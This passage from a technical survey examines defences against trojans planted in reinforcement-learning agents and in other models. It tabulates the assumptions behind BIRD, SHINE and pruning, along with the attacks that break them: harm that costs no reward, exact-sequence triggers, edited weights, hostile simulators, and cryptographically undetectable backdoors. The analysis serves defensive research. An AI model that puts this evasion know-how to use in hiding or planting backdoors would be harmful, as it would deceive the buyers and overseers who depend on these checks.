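| Qbert | 150 | 173 | 12,694 | 13,488 | 13,389 |
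| Seaquest | 146 | 159 | 1,686 | 1,719 | 1,741 |
| SMAC, QMIX team | 6.5% | 6.7% | 70.9% | 74.4% | 70.2% |
| SMAC, COMA team | 1.3% | 5.3% | 90.7% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 16.5% | 18.4% | 46.7% | 52.8% | 48.2% |
| Sumo-Humans | 11.2% | 12.5% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 27.2% |
| Run-To-Goal-Ants | 22.5% | 21.5% | 43.1% | 49.7% | 44.2% |

BIRD's recovery ranges from 0.76 to 0.98 and is lowest in the robot games. The repair can also lower the clean return, which fell by 13% in Space Invaders.

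Resetting seems to be essential. When Chen and colleagues retrained without it, the COMA team won 6.7% of triggered games, barely more than before the repair, compared with 90.7% with resetting. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the win rate was 29.5% without resetting and 46.7% with it. On Qbert, the published result without resetting is 0, lower than the unrepaired agent's 150. Either the retraining ruined that policy or the entry is a mistake.

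These results do not establish that the overlap hypothesis is the reason. BIRD ranks neurons by their activation under the trigger, not by how much the trigger changes it. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 9 with or without the trigger, while another rises from 0.2 to 5 when the trigger appears. BIRD would reset the first before the second, although only the second responds to the trigger. Neurons that are always highly active would also rank near the top for any trigger, so the rankings for two triggers would overlap even if the triggers had nothing in common. A better test would compare this overlap with the overlap between two clean observations, and compare BIRD's repair with resetting the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

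An attacker can try to avoid creating very active neurons by penalizing large weights during training. Chen and colleagues trained five Space Invaders agents this way. BIRD still raised the triggered return from 170 to 512, while the clean return fell only from 582 to 563. The penalty also weakened the attack, since the trigger had reduced the return to 19 in trojaned agents trained without it. Heavier poisoning made repair harder. When the attacker added the trigger to 40% of training states instead of 10%, the return after repair was only 428 with the trigger and 471 without it.

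### Retraining with the real trigger

SHINE restores the trigger by explaining failed episodes, then retrains the agent in the environment where those failures occurred. The planted trigger keeps appearing there, so the agent can learn from the true rewards how to respond to it. SHINE uses the restored trigger to sort observations into clean and triggered ones. An inaccurate restored trigger is therefore less of a problem for SHINE than for BIRD, which has only the restored trigger to train on.

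Yuan and colleagues maximise an estimate of the new policy's return under two limits:

$$\max_{\hat\pi}\ \hat\eta(\pi)+\sum_{\hat s}\hat\rho(\hat s)\sum_a\hat\pi(a\mid\hat s)A(\hat s,a)$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat s}\big[\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big]\le\varepsilon,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

Here π is the old policy and π̂ is the new one. The observations ŝ come from the operating environment, and some contain the trigger. The observations s are clean. The estimate becomes unreliable if the policy changes too much at once, so the limit on ŝ keeps each change small. The limit on s preserves normal performance.

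The default ε is 0.01. If the agent chooses an action with probability 0.90, this lets the probability fall to about 0.85, which is far too small a change to remove a trojan in one update. Suppose the trojaned policy takes the harmful action with probability 0.99 when the trigger is present, and a good repair lowers this to 0.1. With two actions, the divergence on triggered observations is about 2.2. If a tenth of all observations contain the trigger, the average divergence is 0.22, or 22 times the limit. The limit on ŝ must therefore apply to each update rather than to the whole repair.

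### What SHINE guarantees

Yuan and colleagues derive two guarantees, that the new policy does at least as well as the old one in the operating environment and that its clean return stays close to the old policy's. The first comes from an existing result about policy training. For some constant C, the new return is at least the estimate above minus C times the largest divergence. Keeping the old policy makes this lower bound equal to the old return, so the policy that maximises the bound cannot do worse. In practice, SHINE limits the average divergence instead of subtracting the largest one, so this guarantee holds only approximately.

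For clean performance, they state that

$$|\eta(\pi)-\eta(\hat\pi)|\ \le\ C\max_s\text{KL}\big(\pi(s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(s)\big)$$

BIRD justifies its own limit with almost the same inequality, but no fixed C makes it true in general. In a game with one decision, where one action earns 1 and the other earns 0, a policy that chooses each with probability 0.5 has a return of 0.5. Raising the probability of the better action to 0.51 changes the return by 0.01 and produces a divergence of 0.0002, so C must be at least 50. Raising it to 0.501 changes the return by 0.001 and produces a divergence of 0.000002, so C must be at least 500, and smaller changes require ever larger values.

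A valid version uses the square root of the divergence. If rewards lie between 0 and 1,

$$|\eta(\pi)-\eta(\hat\pi)|\ \le\ \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\max_s\text{KL}\big(\pi(s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(s)\big)}$$

The reasoning behind the limit still holds, because a smaller divergence means a smaller possible loss. But the bound can be too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and a divergence of 0.01, it allows a loss of about 707, although no return can exceed 100.

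The inequality also uses the largest divergence, whereas SHINE limits the average. A policy could stay within an average divergence of 0.01 while completely changing its behaviour in one observation out of 250. On the lava grid, that observation might be the one where the agent passes through the gap.

SHINE also depends on correctly identifying which observations are clean. If the restored trigger is wrong, SHINE may classify triggered observations as clean, and the limit meant to preserve normal behaviour will preserve the trojan. This may explain the poor results when Yuan and colleagues used the same retraining with triggers from Neural Cleanse. The QMIX team's win rate rose only from 19.6% to 23.8%, while retraining without any restored trigger raised it to 82.6%. The COMA team's win rate fell from 62.0% to 21.9%, so something else must also have gone wrong in that case.

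SHINE also depends on the operating environment giving true rewards. An attacker who can both place the trigger and alter the rewards could use the retraining to strengthen the trojan.

### SHINE and direct retraining

Yuan and colleagues compared SHINE with direct retraining. Direct retraining trains the agent in the same environment but uses neither a restored trigger nor SHINE's limits. The trigger appears only some of the time in these tests. The recovery columns compare each result with the agent's clean performance before the repair.

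| Setting | Before | Direct retraining | SHINE | Recovery, direct | Recovery, SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −0.010 | 0.032 | 0.728 | 0.06 | 1.07 |
| Breakout | 16.4 | 20.4 | 28.6 | 0.67 | 2.06 |
| Space Invaders | 108 | 639 | 833 | 0.92 | 1.26 |
| SMAC, QMIX team | 19.6% | 82.6% | 99.1% | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| SMAC, COMA team | 62.0% | 88.9% | 92.3% | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 17.9% | 27.8% | 48.2% | 0.31 | 0.95 |
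| Sumo-Humans | 10.4% | 23.6% | 32.4% | 0.70 | 1.16 |
| Run-To-Goal-Ants | 16.2% | 37.6% | 52.4% | 0.60 | 1.01 |

The gap between SHINE and direct retraining was largest in Pong. In six of the eight settings, direct retraining had a recovery of at least 0.6, so training with the real trigger and the true rewards achieves much of the recovery on its own. Even in Pong, the gap was much smaller when the trojan made the agent act at random instead of forcing one action, with SHINE scoring 0.53 and direct retraining 0.41.

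A recovery above 1 means that the repaired agent did better in the operating environment than it had in a clean environment before the repair. Extra training can explain this, but removing a trojan cannot. When Yuan and colleagues applied SHINE to a clean Breakout agent, its score in the operating environment rose from 19.5 to 25.0. The trojaned agent gained 12.2 points, so perhaps nearly half of its gain came from the extra training.

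The limits seem to protect clean performance. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the clean Pong score from 0.73 to 0.33, close to the 0.29 of direct retraining. The score in the operating environment hardly changed, at 0.71. Retraining with the looser limit therefore harmed clean performance almost as much as direct retraining did, but it did not fail against the trigger as direct retraining had, and the cause of that failure is unclear.

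SHINE can also repair a policy without clean observations. When the trigger was in every frame, Yuan and colleagues created substitutes for clean frames by masking out the restored trigger. After the repair, the Pong agent scored 0.81 with the trigger and 0.71 without it, and the Breakout agent's clean score fell from 22.3 to 20.4.

### Pruning

Pruning removes neurons instead of retraining them. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) introduced the usual method for image and speech classifiers. The defender runs the network on clean inputs, removes the least active neurons first, and stops when normal accuracy starts to fall. The defender then trains the network briefly on clean data to repair the damage. The method assumes that the trojan occupies spare neurons that clean inputs rarely activate. Pruning reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to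 35% on traffic signs.

A defender who has restored the trigger can instead use it to look for suspicious neurons. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) describes how Neural Cleanse ranks each neuron by the difference between its average activation on clean inputs and on triggered ones. The defender then prunes neurons, starting with the largest difference, until the trigger stops working. This avoids BIRD's problem with neurons that are always active, but it relies on the trojan causing large changes in activation.

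Pruning dormant neurons is riskier for a policy than for a classifier. A good agent seldom gets into trouble, so the neurons that help it recover may be inactive for most of a clean run. A neuron that has an activation of 5 in 1% of frames and 0 in the rest averages 0.05, less than a useless neuron with a constant activation of 0.1. A defender who prunes the neurons with the lowest average activation first would remove the useful one before the useless one, and the damage might not show until the agent next came close to a hazard such as lava.

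Few studies have tested pruning on agents. *State Backdoor* (2026) pruned a robot policy that acts on camera images and written instructions and had been trojaned with a trigger in the robot's physical state. The attack's success rate stayed above 90% as the share of pruned neurons rose to 10%, while normal performance declined. However, the paper describes its method as removing neurons with large weights, so the result is little evidence of whether removing dormant neurons, as *Fine-Pruning* did, would have worked.

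A trojan may also share its neurons with normal behaviour. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested the original rule on spiking networks, classifiers whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. The attack left the labels of its training examples unchanged, so the network learned the trigger with neurons that it also used for normal inputs. Pruning with accuracy losses of up to four points did not consistently reduce the attack's success. By contrast, *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) rewrites neurons that are dormant when an AI agent performs harmless tasks. Those neurons are obvious candidates for pruning, but a particular pruning rule may still fail to remove the trojan.

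Pruning can also damage models that never had a trojan. In a TrojAI test on image classifiers, accuracy after simple weight pruning was 71% for trojaned models and only 51% for clean ones, and 24% of attacks still succeeded.

### Testing a repair without the planted trigger

Researchers could check these repairs with the planted trigger, but a real defender has only the restored one. In BIRD's early experiments, agents that were still vulnerable to the planted trigger would have passed a test with the restored one.

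A stricter test would search for new triggers after the repair, preferably with a different method. For example, a defender could use triggers from PolicyCleanse to repair an agent and then test it with the tree search from Plan2Cleanse. If 100 independent searches find nothing, the defender can be 95% confident that each search has less than a 3% chance of success. But the trojan may still be there, because both methods rely on partial triggers that lower the return. A repair could teach the agent to ignore partial triggers while it still responds to the complete one, and every search would then fail.

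For their attack on an already trained policy, Vyas and colleagues prove that the trojaned policy has the same expected return on clean inputs as a clean policy with the neurons on the trojan's path pruned. A good return on clean inputs therefore cannot show whether the path is still active.

The defender also has to test the policy after the repair, because the repair can activate a trojan. *UBA-ORL* (2026) describes an attack on agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings, in which the trojan stays hidden until the owner removes the influence of some of those recordings. In one case, the trigger initially appeared to improve performance by 9.3%. After approximate unlearning, the trigger lowered performance by 25% to 33% in the three cases tested.

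Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a trojan without harming normal performance remains unsolved, and that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. On image classifiers, they found that 7% of attacks still succeeded even when a network was trained to correct the classifier's activations. The same rate could be much more serious for an agent. If each triggered step had an independent 7% chance of causing the harmful action, a trigger that stayed in view for 20 steps would cause it at least once 77% of the time. They advise organisations to combine several safeguards, including filtering inputs and monitoring the model while it runs.

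## Which assumptions a trojan can break

Combining defences helps only if a single trojan cannot get past all of them. Most defences for policies rely on a few shared assumptions, so two methods that look different can fail for the same reason.

| Assumption | Defences that rely on it | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger is small or looks unnatural | Neural Cleanse, BIRD, SHINE, safe-subspace projection | A trigger that rescales the whole observation, or a lava cross |
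| The trigger distorts the value function | BIRD, monitors of value estimates | A policy whose weights someone edited after training |
| The harm lowers the reward | BIRD, SHINE, PolicyCleanse, Plan2Cleanse | A different route that costs the agent nothing |
| The trojan reacts to near-matches of its trigger | BIRD, PolicyCleanse, Plan2Cleanse | One exact, rare sequence of moves |
| Retraining reaches the component that holds the trojan | Fine-tuning and the repairs in BIRD, SHINE and PolicyCleanse | Compromised training software |
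| The defender has a clean environment | BIRD, safe-subspace projection, activation monitors, BehaviorGuard | A simulator built by the attacker |

BIRD depends on all six assumptions. PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse share their main assumptions, so a defender probably gains less from running both than from running one alongside an activation monitor.

### Large triggers and real objects

The rescaled observations of LavaWorld break the assumption that triggers are small, and the lava cross breaks the assumption that they look unnatural. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* adds a physical example, in which a small robot has to wait at an intersection until another robot has crossed. The trigger is a plus-shaped piece of foam that hangs in front of the waiting robot's depth camera. When it is there, the robot drives forward and hits the other one. The attacker needs no access to the camera, and a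 defence that removed the foam from the observation would hide a real object from the robot. In simulation, the trigger produced the target action 92% of the time. The evidence from real robots is recorded runs, with no success rate.

Rathbun and colleagues see a more general problem in that BIRD and the safe-subspace projection work only against certain triggers, while many attacks can plant almost any trigger. An attacker who knows which defence the buyer uses can choose a trigger it does not cover.

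### Trojans that leave the value estimate alone

The SleeperNets attack keeps the value of a triggered state at 1 or below. *SleeperNets* also proves that the altered rewards do not change the value of any clean state. Comparing the value network's predictions with clean returns would therefore not reveal the trojan.

The attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* is even harder for BIRD. In the paper's theory, an agent loses nothing during training by taking the target action, so the best policy has the same value with the trigger as without it. Neither a search for higher value estimates nor a monitor for sudden rises or drops in them would find anything.

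### Harm that costs no reward

Suppose an attacker wants a delivery robot on the lava grid to pass a square where someone is waiting to rob it. If a route through that square is as long as the robot's original route, the trojan can switch the robot to it without changing its reward. BIRD's score would be 0, SHINE would have no failed episode to explain, and the two searches would find no collapse. Retraining on the true rewards would not help either, because they are the same for both routes.

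A slightly longer route would be almost as hard to notice. Under the grid's reward rule, two extra steps lower the reward by 0.018. If ordinary rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the defender knows the clean average, this loss reaches two standard errors after about 120 triggered episodes. If the trigger appears in only one episode out of 200 and the defender averages over all episodes, reaching that level takes about 5 million episodes.

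Some published attacks come close to this case. Rathbun and colleagues note that the player in Breakout can often stand still for several steps without penalty. When they limited rewards to the game's normal range, two older attacks still made the Breakout agent stand still at least 99% of the time. In Frogger, where one wrong move can end the game, the same attacks succeeded at most 46% of the time. A trojan that barely hurts the agent's performance may therefore be easier to plant as well as harder to detect.

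In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas and colleagues inserted trojans into trained Atari agents by editing their weights. In Space Invaders and Beam Rider, the trigger made the agents take the target action every time, but their returns fell by only 73% and 76%. BIRD flags a policy when the loss in return reaches 90% of the maximum, so it would not flag either of these even if it restored their triggers perfectly.

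Weight classifiers and activation monitors do not rely on a drop in return to detect a trojan. But the trojans in their main tests sent agents into lava, so those results are weak evidence of how well these methods detect a trojan that does not lower the return.

### One exact sequence

Suppose an agent with a trojan shares a grid with another agent that has five possible moves, and the trojan responds only to one exact sequence of ten moves by the other agent. There are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, such sequences. If each correct move slightly lowered the trojaned agent's return, a search could find the moves one at a time in at most 50 tries. If nothing happens until the whole sequence is right, 1,000 random attempts have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. If the trojan also responded to sequences with one or two wrong moves, 761 sequences would trigger it, and 1,000 random attempts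 would have about a 7.5% chance of finding one.

The trojans that PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse found tolerated inexact triggers, but an attacker who edits weights directly does not depend on what the network learns. In the attack by Vyas and colleagues, the attacker can choose how closely an observation must match the trigger.

### Retraining with compromised software

Vyas and colleagues also describe an attack hidden in the training software. A compromised component tampers with the agent's experience, so every policy trained with it acquires the trojan. A defender who repairs a policy with the same software reintroduces the trojan.

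They argue, but do not test, that the attack withstands every defence that relies on retraining, including BIRD and SHINE. Their argument requires the defender to reuse the compromised component. Retraining with a clean copy should work as well as it does against an ordinary trojan. The finished policy carries the trojan in its weights, so the attack gives no special protection against methods that check the policy for a trojan without retraining it.

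A network can also be built to resist retraining. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same outputs. The new network has a gradient of zero for every training objective, so gradient descent never changes its weights. A buyer who tried to fine-tune it would probably become suspicious when nothing changed.

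### A simulator built by the attacker

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, the simulator's developer carries out the attack without reading or changing the agent's rewards. The paper argues that BIRD and the safe-subspace projection cannot help because they need clean data, which the hostile environment does not provide. That is true for an owner with no other source of data, but an owner who can run the policy in a second simulator or on a real robot could still collect clean observations.

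The tampering would be difficult to spot during training, because developers often add random disturbances to a simulator to prepare robots for the real world, and the attacker's changes can look much the same. As an immediate precaution, the paper recommends simulators whose code the owner can inspect, though inspection can also miss tampering.

### What the newer studies tested

Only one of these three studies of newer attacks ran any of the defences in the table of assumptions, although the attacks are often cited as evidence that existing defences fail.

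| Study and attack | How often the trigger produced the target action | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|
| *SleeperNets* | 100% in six environments | None |
| *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, edited weights | 99–100% in six Atari games | BIRD and SHINE |
| *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, compromised software | 23–100% in the same games | None |
| *Beware Untrusted Simulators* | 92% to almost 100% in nine main tasks | None |

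Vyas and colleagues applied BIRD and SHINE to agents with edited weights and, for comparison, to agents with ordinary TrojDRL trojans. The table gives average returns after each defence. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

| Game | Defence | TrojDRL | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | BIRD | 20.0 | −19.9 |
| Pong | SHINE | 20.9 | −20.4 |
| Breakout | BIRD | 275 | 16.9 |
| Breakout | SHINE | 330 | 5.0 |
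| Space Invaders | BIRD | 548 | 264 |
| Space Invaders | SHINE | 545 | 190 |

Both defences repaired the ordinary trojans, which gives SHINE some independent support after the failed attempt to reproduce it. Against edited weights, they did almost nothing in Pong and Breakout. In Space Invaders, where a clean agent scores about 600, BIRD recovered roughly a quarter of the lost score and SHINE about 7%, assuming the trigger cuts the score by 73%, to about 160. These figures measure only repair, so they don't show whether BIRD would have flagged the policies.

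BIRD's failure makes sense, because no altered reward reached the value network. SHINE's failure is more surprising, because SHINE retrains the agent where the real trigger appears. The defences' focus on observations, which Vyas and colleagues blame, doesn't fully explain it. Perhaps an agent that always takes the target action never discovers a better one, although SHINE did repair the TrojDRL agent in Pong, which took its target action 99% of the time.

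*SleeperNets* acknowledges that its attack can need rewards far outside the normal range. When Rathbun and colleagues later enforced the normal range, the attack's success rate fell to 56% in Qbert, 11% in Pacman and 0% in Frogger at the higher of two poisoning rates, though it stayed at 100% in Breakout. Enforcing the range protects only an owner who trains the agent, and they designed their inception attack to stay within it. That attack still reached 93% in a network defence task and 62% in a driving task where SleeperNets reached less than 2%. Among the defences for policies that are already trained, the autoencoder in *ORAN-DEFEND* did well against SleeperNets, but the projection did not.

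### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor in a two-class classifier could defeat every possible test, including ones nobody has invented yet, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold.

Let h be a classifier from honest training and h̃ one from a malicious trainer. A test D returns 1 if it raises an alarm. The backdoor is undetectable if every test that runs in a feasible amount of time satisfies

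$$\big|\Pr[D(h)=1]-\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]\big|\le\text{a negligible amount}$$

"Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as the length k of the cryptographic key grows. The first probability is the test's false alarm rate and the second is its recall. If they are almost equal, the test is no better than guessing.

Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Anyone can check a message's signature, but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce one. The malicious trainer adds a signature check to the classifier, so that the classifier changes its answer when one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. This trigger is an extreme version of the exact ten-move sequence, because an almost correct signature has no effect.

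The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, a tester who can only query the classifier cannot tell that it has a backdoor. A tester with the full network cannot find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ either. However, that tester might recognise the signature check by reading the network. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone create new ones.

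The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a particular kind of network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x)=\text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The g's and b's are random, and training sets only the w's. The malicious trainer follows the training procedure but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding a small secret key to x then flips the sign of every cosine. A sum of 0.7 becomes about −0.7, and the classifier gives the other answer.

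Detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems, whose presumed difficulty underlies much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for one-hidden-layer networks with ReLU units, a common type of neuron, under a different assumption. In both backdoors, the same key works on every input, so a defender who obtained one triggered input and its original could find the key by subtraction. The signature version avoids this weakness.

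### What would have to hold for policies

The signature result seems to extend easily to policies. Until a valid signature appears, the original and trojaned policies act identically, so they produce the same episodes and returns. A buyer who can only run the policy would have to come across a valid signature to notice a difference. The attacker would need enough control over the observation to deliver a signature, which is probably easier with a camera image than with an opponent's movements.

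The second result is further from practice. Its proof allows any efficient method of setting the w's, so it should also cover a two-action policy that learns only its last layer by reinforcement learning. But most policies in this literature learn all their layers. The secret pattern would have to survive that training, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it can. Policies with memory or continuous actions would need further proofs.

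The leading detectors in the TrojAI rounds had AUCs of 0.98 or higher, so the trojans in those rounds were clearly not of this kind. But if the theorems' assumptions hold, no efficient test can guarantee that an arbitrary network from an untrusted seller is free of trojans.

How a backdoor is planted also affects which assumptions it can break. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can only label training examples as triggered or normal, so the model must learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training run and obtain a rule for recognizing triggers with the same error rates. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

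Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof. When the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the trigger depended on a cryptographically hard rule, both stayed at chance.

The proof gives a buyer of policies only limited assurance. It does not cover edited weights or tampered randomness, and it assumes independent training examples, whereas an agent's actions affect what it sees next. It also requires examples of the trigger. One example is enough to learn an exact ten-move sequence, but without any, the defender still has to search 9.8 million possibilities. Kaneko treats getting such examples as a separate problem.

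### Removal without detection

A defender may still be able to remove a backdoor that no test can detect. The theorems are about telling backdoored classifiers from clean ones, which a defence does not need to do if it treats every classifier the same way. The safe-subspace projection, for example, cleans every observation without first deciding whether the policy has a trojan.

Goldwasser and colleagues analyse another way of cleaning inputs, in which the defender averages the classifier's answers over many slightly altered copies of each input. This neutralises triggers much smaller than the alterations, and reduces accuracy only slightly if the correct answers change smoothly with the input. An attacker who knows the size of the alterations can use a larger trigger.

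Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that an attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a chosen target, so that altered copies of the target get the wrong answer too. Their methods can instead query the model at random inputs that need not be close to the suspect one, an idea that comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors.

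Suppose the correct answer for a number x is 3x modulo 101 (the remainder after dividing 3x by 101), and the model is right for all but two of the 101 possible inputs. For x = 20 it returns 7 instead of 60. The defender can recover the correct answer without knowing which inputs, if any, are corrupted. She picks a random number, say 35, and queries the model on 20 + 35 = 55 and on 35. The model returns 64 and 4, which differ by 60, the correct answer. Each query has at most a 2 in 101 chance of hitting a corrupted input, so one attempt fails less than 4% of the time. Taking the majority of three attempts reduces this to under 0.5%.

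Goldwasser and colleagues prove that methods of this type work for three classes of problem. If the correct labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and functions of only a few inputs, the defender can produce an entire clean model. If the labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, the defender can clean the answer for one input at a time, which takes less computation. The methods need only query access to the suspect model, and they guarantee essentially the same result whether or not that model had a backdoor.

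A 2024 analysis by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu treats backdoor defence as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses the true function and the backdoor, and the input to classify is random. Defence is possible for some classes of function but not for others, so removal without detection also has limits.

For a policy, the correct action would have to be a simple function of the observation. This is plausible on a small lava grid, where the right move may depend on a few squares, but much less plausible for an Atari game with 28,224 pixel values. The defender also needs typical observations as queries, and some of these may contain the trigger if the attacker controls the environment. The cleaned policy's errors would also add up over an episode, as a monitor's false alarms do. One wrong step can end the episode on the lava grid, and in other environments it can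 take the agent to states the defender never sampled.
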